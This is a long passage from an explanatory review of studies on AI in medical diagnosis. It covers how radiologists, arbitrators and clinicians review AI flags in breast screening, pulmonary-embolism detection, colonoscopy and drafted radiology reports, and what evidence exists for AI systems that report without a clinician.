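Some of the losses reflect ordinary variation between arbitrators. In the two-human arm, which used no AI, the pairs dismissed 26 cancers that the original arbitrators had recalled. The study design made such losses likely because the original programme had recalled every woman with a screen-detected cancer, so a new pair could only uphold or cancel those recalls.

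The AI arm met the formal test of being no worse than the human arm, within a margin of five percentage points. That margin is loose for specificity, because a five-point drop would mean more than 2,200 extra false recalls. The measured results were much closer. The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better with AI, and specificity was 0.3 points higher with AI.

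The AI halved the number of initial human readings but created more arbitration. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. The proportional increase was much smaller at the other centre, from 2,558 to 3,125, because it was already arbitrating cases on which both readers agreed. The AI could not process 8.7% of the women's mammograms, for reasons such as breast implants, and these would still need two human readers. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

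### The 93 cancers that arbitrators overruled

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 women with cancer whom arbitrators in the AI arm decided not to recall. Only the first human reader had flagged the other 24. Of the 93 cancers, 13 were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Xi and Golden (2026), two Google employees, write in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that the arbitrators "mistakenly overruled" the AI in these 93 cases.

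That description leaves out where the AI had placed its marks, which Warren and colleagues could check for 84 of the women:

- In 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas.
- In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
- In 36, it had marked the wrong place.

In the last group, the AI had drawn a box around tissue that was not the cancer, and the arbitrators rejected that finding. They had not misjudged the boxed tissue, although a recall might have led to the cancer by luck. The study still counts these cases as correct AI recalls because it scores each examination as a whole.

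Even a mark in the right place might not have led to a diagnosis. The 13 screen-detected cancers are the clearest losses, because the original programme had recalled those women and confirmed the disease. The other 80 cancers were diagnosed months or years later, and some may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the screening mammograms for 119 interval cancers and could see no abnormality on 82 of them. A recall doesn't guarantee detection either. Among the 1% of Norwegian examinations that an AI scored as most suspicious, Hovda and colleagues found 147 that preceded an interval cancer. Doctors had recalled and examined 21 of those women at the time and found no cancer.

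The arbitrators upheld most of the AI's recalls for cancers that other readers had also recognised, but overruled most of its recalls for cancers that appeared later. The published rates imply that the AI flagged about 330 of the screen-detected cancers, of which the arbitrators overruled 4%, and about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, of which they overruled 76%. They also overruled 74% of its false recalls (2,307 of 3,124), so a woman whose cancer would appear later was no more likely to keep her recall than a healthy woman was.

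Earlier mammograms may explain part of this. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all those whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. This AI does not use earlier images, so it could not take into account whether a marked area had changed. A reader could, but if she saw no change in three years, that evidence misled her in these cases. The overruled scans also had more false boxes, an average of 1.27 each compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. The AI did not display its confidence in each box or the type of abnormality it had found, so the arbitrators had little other information with which to judge the boxes.

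### What the AI flags on its own

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared the same AI, working alone, with the first human reader. The study used 115,973 mammograms from five English services, including the two London centres, and again followed women for 39 months.

The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first reader. The AI flagged about 208 more of the 2,001 women with cancer than the first reader did. It also flagged about 1,000 more healthy women, or about five for each additional cancer. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the next-round cancers, which the programme had missed, but failed to flag about 9% of the cancers that the programme had found.

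The location problem affects this comparison too. At the two centres with the necessary records, the AI had marked the right spot in 58% of the interval cancers and 53% of the next-round cancers it flagged. The human readers had not marked their findings digitally, so Kelly and colleagues could not make the same check, and the readers may also have flagged some cancers because of a finding in the wrong place.

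The normal alternative to AI alone is two readers with arbitration, rather than a single reader. Figures from the two London centres allow a rough comparison with that process. The AI alone flagged about 440 women with cancer and 3,124 healthy women. After a human reader and arbitration, the AI arm recalled 356 women with cancer and about 1,440 healthy women. Removing the humans would therefore have meant recalling about 80 more women with cancer and 1,700 more healthy women, or roughly 20 healthy women for each woman with cancer. Nearly all of the 80 had interval or next-round cancers, about half of which the AI had marked in the wrong place.

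This estimate is somewhat unfair to AI alone, because the developers and researchers chose its threshold knowing that arbitrators would filter the results.

#### Which cancers each reader misses

Kelly and colleagues found that the AI caught 231 cancers that both human readers had missed, while the human second reader caught 40 that both the first reader and the AI had missed. At four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which may have made the two humans' errors more alike and the AI's contribution look larger. The counts were also taken before arbitration, where arbitrators would probably have overruled the AI on many of the 231.

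Kelly and colleagues classed 35 of the 40 cancers that only the human caught as higher-risk, along with 215 of the 231 that only the AI caught. Their definition includes every invasive cancer, though, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a tumour would have grown. The enriched reading experiment by Sossavi and colleagues gives more detail on a much smaller number of cancers. The eight that its AI missed averaged 10 mm across, and seven appeared as a simple mass. The 15 that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16 mm, and six were lobular, a type that made up only 15 of the 95 cancers in the study.

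Human readers also gain more from a woman's history than the AI does. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammogram, the AI flagged 7.1% and the first reader flagged 11.8%, yet the AI found at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, the AI flagged more women than the human readers. The same AI could therefore produce different error patterns in new and returning patients.

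#### A threshold that did not hold

Kelly and colleagues then ran the AI on 9,266 new mammograms at two services without showing readers the results. They had set its threshold using images from 2016, and the new images were from 2023 and 2024. In the first weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

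They attribute the problem partly to newer mammography machines and partly to human readers having become more selective. In double reading, a fault like this would have sent the arbitrators so many extra cases that they would have noticed. With AI alone, it would have sent roughly one woman in eight for further tests, which would have shown up quickly in the recall rate. But a fault that made the AI clear too many women could go unnoticed until interval cancers appeared.

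### Extra reviews that found 11 cancers

A weakness of the studies of old mammograms is that nobody recalled the women whom only the AI flagged. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a 2023 study in north-east Scotland in which doctors could act on those flags. The 10,889 women first had normal double reading, which found 106 cancers. A different company's AI then flagged 1,345 women whom the humans had cleared, and reviewers looked at their scans again. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers, seven of them invasive.

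One in five of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same as in the centre's ordinary screening. If the AI had recalled all 1,345 women itself, the known yield would have been one cancer per 122 recalls. The true yield may be higher, because some of the 1,290 women the reviewers cleared may have had cancer. The three-year follow-up that would show this is not yet available.

The reviewers dismissed most flags quickly, spending 30 seconds or less on 63% of them. Their most common reason, given for 54% of the women they cleared, was that nothing had changed since the previous mammogram. For another 30%, the marked area looked benign. The London arbitrators may have dismissed some real cancers on the same grounds, so GEMINI's low recall rate is not proof that the reviewers were right. But the AI also corrected human mistakes, as arbitrators had already cleared four of the 11 women.

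In one workload-reduction scenario that GEMINI also simulated, the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need recalling. This would still have detected all 106 cancers, while cutting recalls by 12% and human reading by 37%. The first reader still looked at every scan, and the simulation assumed that she would read as carefully knowing that no colleague would read after her.

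In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study that the GEMINI paper summarises, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. In both countries, the gains were modest and a human could stop the AI's false alarms from reaching the woman.

### Fewer human readings in a randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial provides the best evidence on whether screening with AI misses fewer dangerous cancers, because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI and then counted interval cancers for two years. Neither GEMINI nor the London study can show whether AI has this effect.

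In a Lund University trial, an AI scored each mammogram and sent most to one radiologist and those with the highest scores to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The university's own announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports a 44% reduction in reading. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test removing human readers completely.

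*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (93 cancers). The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. It did not establish a reduction, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

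The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). This is consistent with AI catching dangerous tumours earlier, but the trial compared these subgroups only descriptively.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The reported rates imply about 338 screen-detected cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of about 76, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. The other extra cancers found with AI raise sensitivity equally, whether or not finding them helps the woman. Some would probably have come to light at the next screen or later, in which case finding them early may have helped.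 Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating those does her no good.

MASAI also changed both the number of radiologists who read a scan and the information they saw. The single radiologist who read each low-scoring scan had the AI's help, so the results do not show that one unaided radiologist would have done as well. They also do not show what the AI would have missed if it had cleared those scans without a radiologist.

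### Leaving low-scoring mammograms unread

Two large studies have estimated how many cancers an AI misses by counting the cancers that radiologists found in scans it had classified as normal. Both used software from the German company Vara.

Hovda and colleagues applied the AI system to just over a million Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021, in which screening had found 5,977 cancers. They then assumed that no radiologist had read the 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% of examinations with the lowest AI scores. The last column shows how quickly missed cancers increase as more examinations go unread.

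| Scans left unread | Screen-detected cancers missed | Cancers missed per 10,000 scans added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 107 | 4 |
| 80% | 200 | 9 |
| 90% | 423 | 22 |

At a threshold of 70%, the programme would miss 1.8% of the cancers it now finds, and its overall sensitivity, counting interval cancers, would fall from 76.7% to about 75%. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% would save another tenth of the reading but more than double the number of missed cancers. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, a US study of 114,229 mammograms, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) say it is still unclear how programmes should choose this threshold.

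Most of the 107 cancers missed at 70% were small, but about 85% were invasive. The invasive ones had a median diameter of 10 mm, compared with 13 mm for the invasive cancers that the AI scored highest. They were also slightly less likely to be high-grade or to have spread to the lymph nodes. The AI was best at detecting the spiky masses typical of cancer, while the cancers it missed appeared mainly as plain masses or as asymmetries between the breasts, which are often harmless. Hovda and colleagues note that earlier mammograms are important for interpreting such findings.

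Twelve of the 107 are more worrying because the AI cleared them even though both radiologists had independently rated them at least moderately suspicious. Twelve in a million examinations is a very small number, but these cases would be hard to explain to the women concerned, and a radiologist who glanced at the scans would probably have caught them.

This analysis does not report how many false recalls would disappear, nor does it count cancers that radiologists had missed and the AI might find among the remaining 30%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both from 461,818 women in the German programme. Its authors include Vara staff.

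In that study, called PRAIM, radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer that displayed the AI's output. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists still read them all. They recalled 3,067 women whose scans had that tag and found 45 cancers. If radiologists had not read the scans tagged normal, they would have missed those 45 cancers and spared 3,022 healthy women a recall, about 67 for each cancer missed.

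The software also had a safety net, which warned radiologists when they had cleared a scan it rated highly suspicious. In the group read with AI, these warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and radiologists found 20 cancers among the scans tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI-supported reading raised cancer detection by 17.6%. If nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15% instead of 2.5%.

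Nearly all of that benefit depends on radiologists, who decided whether to act on the safety-net warnings and rejected most of those they saw. The result supports letting AI clear the least suspicious scans while humans read the rest, but it does not support letting AI recall women by itself. The gain in detection included many more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, a pre-invasive disease that does not always progress, so some of the additional diagnoses may not have helped the women who received them.

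The count of 45 may also be too low, because automation bias may have made some radiologists less careful with scans tagged normal, and the simulation would not include the cancers they overlooked. Among these scans, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the group read with AI and 2.3 in the group read without it. However, they did not recall fewer of these women when they used AI (1.2% with AI and 1.1% without), which is hard to explain by inattention alone. The radiologists also chose which scans to read with AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Eisemann and colleagues had not yet counted interval cancers, which would show how many tumours both the AI and the radiologists had passed as normal.

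## AI-assisted reading in routine hospital care

Radiologists who work with an AI every day for years may learn which of its findings to reject, or they may stop looking closely. Most reader experiments last only a few sessions, so they can't show such changes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied one AI over about five years of ordinary use in a US hospital system. The AI looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The condition kills more than 30% of patients without treatment and fewer than 10% with treatment.

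### An AI for lung clots at eight sites

The study covers 117,063 CT scans of patients with suspected clots, which 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. When the AI detects a clot, the software moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. But the typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of her cases before the alert arrived. The AI therefore served mainly as a second check while she read a scan, and rarely changed which patient she looked at first.

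The eight sites began using the AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, so researchers may be able to identify its effects by comparing a site that has just started with sites that are still waiting, over the same months. This comparison removes the influence of anything that changed everywhere at once. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan such an analysis, but their results so far only describe scans before and after each site started, which cannot separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same years.

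Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The researchers take this gap as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But the AI clears far more scans than it flags, so the same number of disagreements makes up a much smaller share of its negative results. Out of every 1,000 scans:

- The AI and the radiologist both reported a clot in 89.
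- Only the AI reported a clot in 17.
- Only the radiologist reported a clot in 16.
- Neither reported a clot in 878.

Radiologists reported clots the AI hadn't flagged about as often as they dismissed clots it had flagged. The study has no independent reference standard, so it can't be used to determine who was right. The AI missed 15% of the clots if the radiologists were always right, and the radiologists missed 16% if the AI was always right.

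### Deaths before and after the AI

In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, the share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.34% before the AI was introduced to 5.13% afterwards. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, although the researchers report no change in mortality. Mortality within a year barely changed (11.71% before and 11.84% after).

The increase in the 30-day death rate does not show that the AI harmed anyone. The later period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the patients may have been sicker. For the same reason, a stable rate would not have shown that the AI was safe.

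Mortality is also an insensitive measure of diagnostic errors. Suppose the AI led radiologists to find five more clots per 1,000 patients, and treatment lowered each of those patients' risk of death by 20 percentage points. That would prevent one death per 1,000 patients, lowering mortality by 0.1 percentage points, which is well within the study's margin of error of about 0.3 points. The radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, so any effect on detection was probably small, unless gains and losses cancelled out.

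### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had not flagged.

Radiologists may have learned from later results that the flags were usually right. They may also have checked less carefully, or worried about their liability if they dismissed a clot the AI had found. The table uses invented numbers for 100 flags, 88 correct and 12 false, to show how learning and less careful checking could produce the same fall.

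| | Correct flags rejected | False flags rejected | All flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Second year, after learning | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Second year, with weaker checking | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Radiologists miss two of the flagged clots and accept two false alarms with learning. If their checking weakens instead, they miss eight clots and accept eight false alarms, so eight healthy patients may receive blood thinners. In the four-rate model, learning lowers only *b*, the rate at which reviewers reject correct alarms, while weaker checking also lowers *a*, the rate at which they reject false ones.

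A better system could also explain the fall, because an AI that raises fewer false flags gives radiologists less to reject. The developer improved the interface during the study, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the core functions stayed the same. Changes in the mix of hospitals may have contributed too. The researchers appear to count years from the first installation in 2019, so sites that joined in 2020 or later would have entered the average partway through.

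To tell these explanations apart, an independent panel could reread a random sample of scans from each year without knowing what the AI or the radiologist had reported. The sample would have to include scans where radiologists accepted the AI's flags, since weaker checking would lead them to accept more false alarms over time. Running a single version of the AI on scans from every year would show whether the software or the patients had changed. Running it on scans from before 2019 would also show how often radiologists disagreed with it when they couldn't see its results.

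A randomised trial could measure the change in behaviour directly. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define two effects that such a trial should estimate:

- Habituation effect = results today with AI, after using it on every earlier case − results today with AI, when using it for the first time
- Skilling effect = results today without AI, after using it on every earlier case − results today without AI, having never used it

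In their proposed design, some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it at randomly chosen times. Long-standing users and newcomers then see similar patients in the same week, so a difference between the two groups of clinicians reflects their experience with the AI. The software records the AI's output even when clinicians can't see it. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed accounted for repeated exposure.

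### Differences between radiologists

Radiologists also varied widely around the average in how often they rejected flags. In the fifth year, about one radiologist in 20 rejected at least half of their flags, while the median radiologist rejected none. Some of this spread is chance, because the half of the radiologists who read the fewest scans received only about 200 flags between them over the whole period, or two or three each. A radiologist who receives two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%.

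Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%, while experience was not clearly related to rejection. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often each radiologist hovered over the image that had triggered the alert. Those who hovered on about a quarter of flags rejected the fewest, at 9%. Radiologists who rarely hovered and those who hovered most often both rejected 19%. The researchers suggest that those who rarely hovered ignored the AI and relied on their own reading, while those who hovered most often examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, two radiologists with the same rejection rate may be checking in different ways.

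### Patients who had a second scan

In cases where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot, the AI had not, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed 54% of the time that the later scan showed no clot. This does not mean that 54% of the original diagnoses were wrong.

A clot can be absent from the second scan even if the first diagnosis was correct. Patients diagnosed with a clot normally receive blood thinners, which stop it growing while the body breaks it down, and small clots can also disappear without treatment. Even when the radiologist and the AI both reported a clot on the first scan, they both reported one on the second in only 36% of cases. If disappearance proved that a diagnosis was wrong, most of these undisputed diagnoses would be wrong too.

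The patients who returned were also few and unusual. The published percentages imply that about 510 patients had a clot that only the radiologist reported and that 48 of them had a second scan, so the 54% is 26 people. Doctors presumably ordered those scans because symptoms persisted, new ones appeared or the diagnosis was in doubt, so the other 460 or so patients may have been quite different. The same AI also reads both scans and can miss the same clot twice, so the second reading is not independent of the first.

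Treatment less easily explains the cases where the AI flagged a clot and the radiologist rejected it, because the radiologist had not diagnosed a clot to treat. Of the 26 patients in this group who had another scan, eight then had a clot that both the radiologist and the AI reported. The radiologist may have wrongly dismissed some of these clots on the first scan, but others may have formed between the scans. Comparing the original and later images side by side would help to distinguish the two.

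### Detection on days without AI

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the final diagnosis matched the AI's in 77.5% of the readings where the AI was wrong. Such errors could become even harder to catch over time because of deskilling, which Emanuel and colleagues give as one of two reasons why review might fail.

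The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI that marks growths on the screen, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

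The centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the study measured how doctors worked on days without a tool they were still using regularly. The doctors may have become less watchful on those days without losing any ability.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

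The study's other results give some support to the critics. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, also below the earlier rate without it, though that difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients could have lowered both rates, although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The fall in detection without AI was also larger among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's change could be due to chance. Doctors with unusually high rates in one period often have lower ones in the next. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

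Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept that a change occurred but call it "skill reallocation", because doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this is safe only if hospitals preserve doctors' ability to work without AI, and they recommend regular practice without it and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that only new trials could show whether the effect is real.

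A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors completely stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after its use. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
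|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's results after using it differed significantly from their results before. The margin of error for the experienced doctors' final rate extends down to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss of several percentage points. It also left out growths under 5 mm, where a fall in vigilance might show first. The two studies can both be right if doctors become less vigilant while they use AI regularly and recover once it is gone. That temporary loss of vigilance would still matter in a hospital where the AI occasionally fails or doesn't work on some patients.

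The Polish result could also affect the interpretation of randomised trials. If doctors find less without AI because they use it on other days, the comparison group does worse than doctors who have never used AI, and the AI looks more helpful than it is. Wang and Baiocchi show that trials which randomise individual cases within the same clinician are open to this kind of bias.

### Learning with AI and making the same errors

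Doctors in training have less skill to lose but may never develop it if they rely on AI from the start. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this by having medical novices diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In one, the researchers randomly assigned the novices to receive an AI's predictions during training, practice, both or neither.

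They also simulated committees of three novices from the same group, in which the third gave an opinion only if the first two disagreed. Three people who are each right 81% of the time would together be right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent. The last column shows how far the committees fell short of this kind of benchmark because their members made the same errors.

| AI available during | Accuracy in practice | Sensitivity compared with no AI | Committee shortfall |
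|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | – | 6 points |
| Training only | 71% | 5 points lower | 7 points |
| Practice only | 75% | 9 points lower | 2 points |
| Both | 81% | 5 points higher | 2 points |

Using AI in only one phase made novices more accurate overall, mostly by reducing false alarms, but it also made them miss more cancers. The two five-point differences in sensitivity are borderline and could be due to chance. In practice, novices who had trained with the AI disagreed with 16% of its correct predictions, compared with 23% for those who had trained without it. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong predictions.

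In the other experiment, some novices had the AI for the first 15 of 30 practice cases, and everyone diagnosed the last 15 without it. On those last 15, the novices who had used the AI were 10 percentage points more accurate than those who never had, and they missed fewer cancers. They had gained skill rather than lost it, at least over a short period. The AI's predictions were mostly correct, so novices may have learned from them as they would from a teacher's answers, which experienced doctors would need less.

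Using the AI in practice did not make novices' errors more similar. An index of shared errors, based on how many others in the group made the same mistake, fell from 47 without AI to 26 with AI in practice and 21 with AI in both training and practice. The index tends to fall whenever people make fewer errors, but the committee results, which allow for individual accuracy, support the same conclusion. The effect of using AI in training alone is less clear, because the index fell slightly while the committees' shortfall rose by a point.

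These results compare novices with one another. Human review depends more on whether a clinician's errors overlap with the AI's. Several doctors could learn the same blind spot from an AI and still differ in their other mistakes, so researchers would also need to compare each doctor's unaided errors with the AI's.

### Reports that an AI drafts first

Some radiologists now edit and sign full reports drafted by an AI. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied this in a 12-hospital US health system between November 2023 and April 2024. They compared 11,980 X-rays reported using AI drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the AI. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds.

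Radiologists added, deleted or replaced a median of 31 words for every 100 in the draft for chest X-rays, and 63 for other X-rays. These counts don't distinguish corrected diagnoses from changes in phrasing. A lightly edited draft may have been accurate, or the radiologist may have read it carelessly.

Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no difference in clinical accuracy or in how often something was missing. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. These results are good evidence against a large fall in quality, but not against rare, serious omissions. If drafts caused one extra dangerous omission in every 500 reports, the 400 AI-assisted reports in the review would probably contain one or none. The later corrections also cover only errors that somebody noticed.

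In a separate part of the study, the researchers used the AI's drafts to search for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without showing the alerts to clinicians. Radiologists' final reports contained 33 cases that needed urgent attention, and the system had flagged 24 of them. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist described a small, suspected or uncertain pneumothorax, while the AI's draft stated that there was no significant one. A radiologist who accepted such a draft would have missed the finding. Because the final reports served as the reference standard, the researchers could not count cases that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

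The AI also flagged findings that human readers missed. One emergency department discharged a patient after the preliminary reader overlooked a large pneumothorax that the system had flagged. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, when a senior radiologist noticed the pneumothorax.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* compares two reports on each patient's X-ray, both by junior radiologists, one written with an AI draft and one without. The reports that began as AI drafts scored slightly higher for quality, averaging 4.36 compared with 4.12. A senior radiologist then revised every report before doctors used it, so the study does not show what would have reached patients if the junior radiologists had been the only check.

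Missing findings are probably the hardest errors to correct in a draft. A radiologist can check a false statement against the image, but to notice an omission she has to search the image as thoroughly as if there were no draft. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reaches a similar conclusion about consultation notes. Omissions are also common in unedited drafts. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers identified missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI drafts and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports.

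A pilot study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), planted one to three errors in half of its simulated draft reports. Radiologists reported faster with the drafts, but only three took part, too few to establish how often radiologists in general leave such errors uncorrected.

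## Diagnostic systems that report without a clinician

A few AI systems now issue some results without any clinician looking at the image, whereas a radiologist who edits an AI draft still signs the report. Most of these systems are used for triage and clear only the patients least likely to have disease.

### Which results go out unread

The Lithuanian company Oxipit developed ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays. Oxipit says the software produces a finished report without a radiologist when it is highly certain that a film shows no abnormality. Every other film goes to a radiologist, so ChestLink never diagnoses a disease. It was the first autonomous chest X-ray product to obtain a Class IIb CE certificate, which allows its sale in Europe. Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April and is seeking approval in other markets (Sectra, 2026).

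Hospitals introduce ChestLink in three stages. It first runs on old films, so that staff can estimate how many it could clear and examine its possible misses one by one. It then runs in the background on new films and is audited, while radiologists still report every film. It starts issuing reports in the third stage, and the audits continue.

The share of chest X-rays that ChestLink clears depends on who is being X-rayed. Oxipit says the system clears about 80% of films from occupational health checks at a large public clinic in Lithuania, because most people having these checks are healthy. At Leiden University Medical Centre, a Dutch teaching hospital, it classes only 15% to 20% of chest X-rays as normal, according to Oxipit.

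Neither site clearly lets AI report without a clinician. Reimbursement rules in Lithuania still require a radiologist to sign every report. But the examining doctor can act on the AI's result before the radiologist signs, so the signature may come too late to count as human review. Leiden has not started autonomous reporting, because a doctor must validate each result first.

In breast screening, the Berlin company Vara announced a similar certificate on 2 September 2026. The press release, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening*, which Vara's investor VI Partners (2026) republished, says that the AI can report clearly normal mammograms by itself and that at least one radiologist reads all the others. A radiologist therefore still decides whether to recall a woman. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. Vara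 does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately, and national guidelines will determine whether they can.

The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main study behind the certificate tested radiologists working with the AI, not the AI clearing mammograms alone. The closest published evidence on mammograms that no radiologist reads comes from the German and Norwegian simulations, which also used Vara's software.

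IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web. In primary care clinics, it checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result are screened again in 12 months.

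When the FDA announced the authorisation, it reported a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5% in a study of 900 patients. About one in eight patients with more than mild disease therefore received a negative result. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and annual screening offers another chance to find these cases, but the AI could make the same mistake on the same eye again.

Tuberculosis programmes use software to read chest X-rays where there are too few people to do it. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended the software as an alternative to a human reader for people aged 15 and over. The software gives each X-ray a score, and the programme chooses the threshold. People above the threshold have a sputum test for the bacteria, while those below it usually have no further test unless they have symptoms.

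Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) tested five of these products on about 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five outperformed the human readers, and any of them could have halved the number of sputum tests while finding at least 90% of cases. At that setting, up to one in ten people with tuberculosis would have gone without a sputum test.

In each of these systems, a radiologist, an eye specialist or a laboratory test can later correct a false alarm, but there is no equivalent check for patients with a negative result.

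### Misses by software and by radiologists on the same films

Danish researchers have most directly compared what the software misses with what radiologists miss. For *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran a commercial tool on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. AuntMinnie identifies the tool as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal.

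The software wrongly cleared 10 of 1,100 abnormal films (0.9%), while the hospitals' own reports missed 299 of 1,078 (28%). Among films with critical abnormalities, the software missed one of 617 and the reports missed 39 of 597. The software's one critical miss was a faint sign of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

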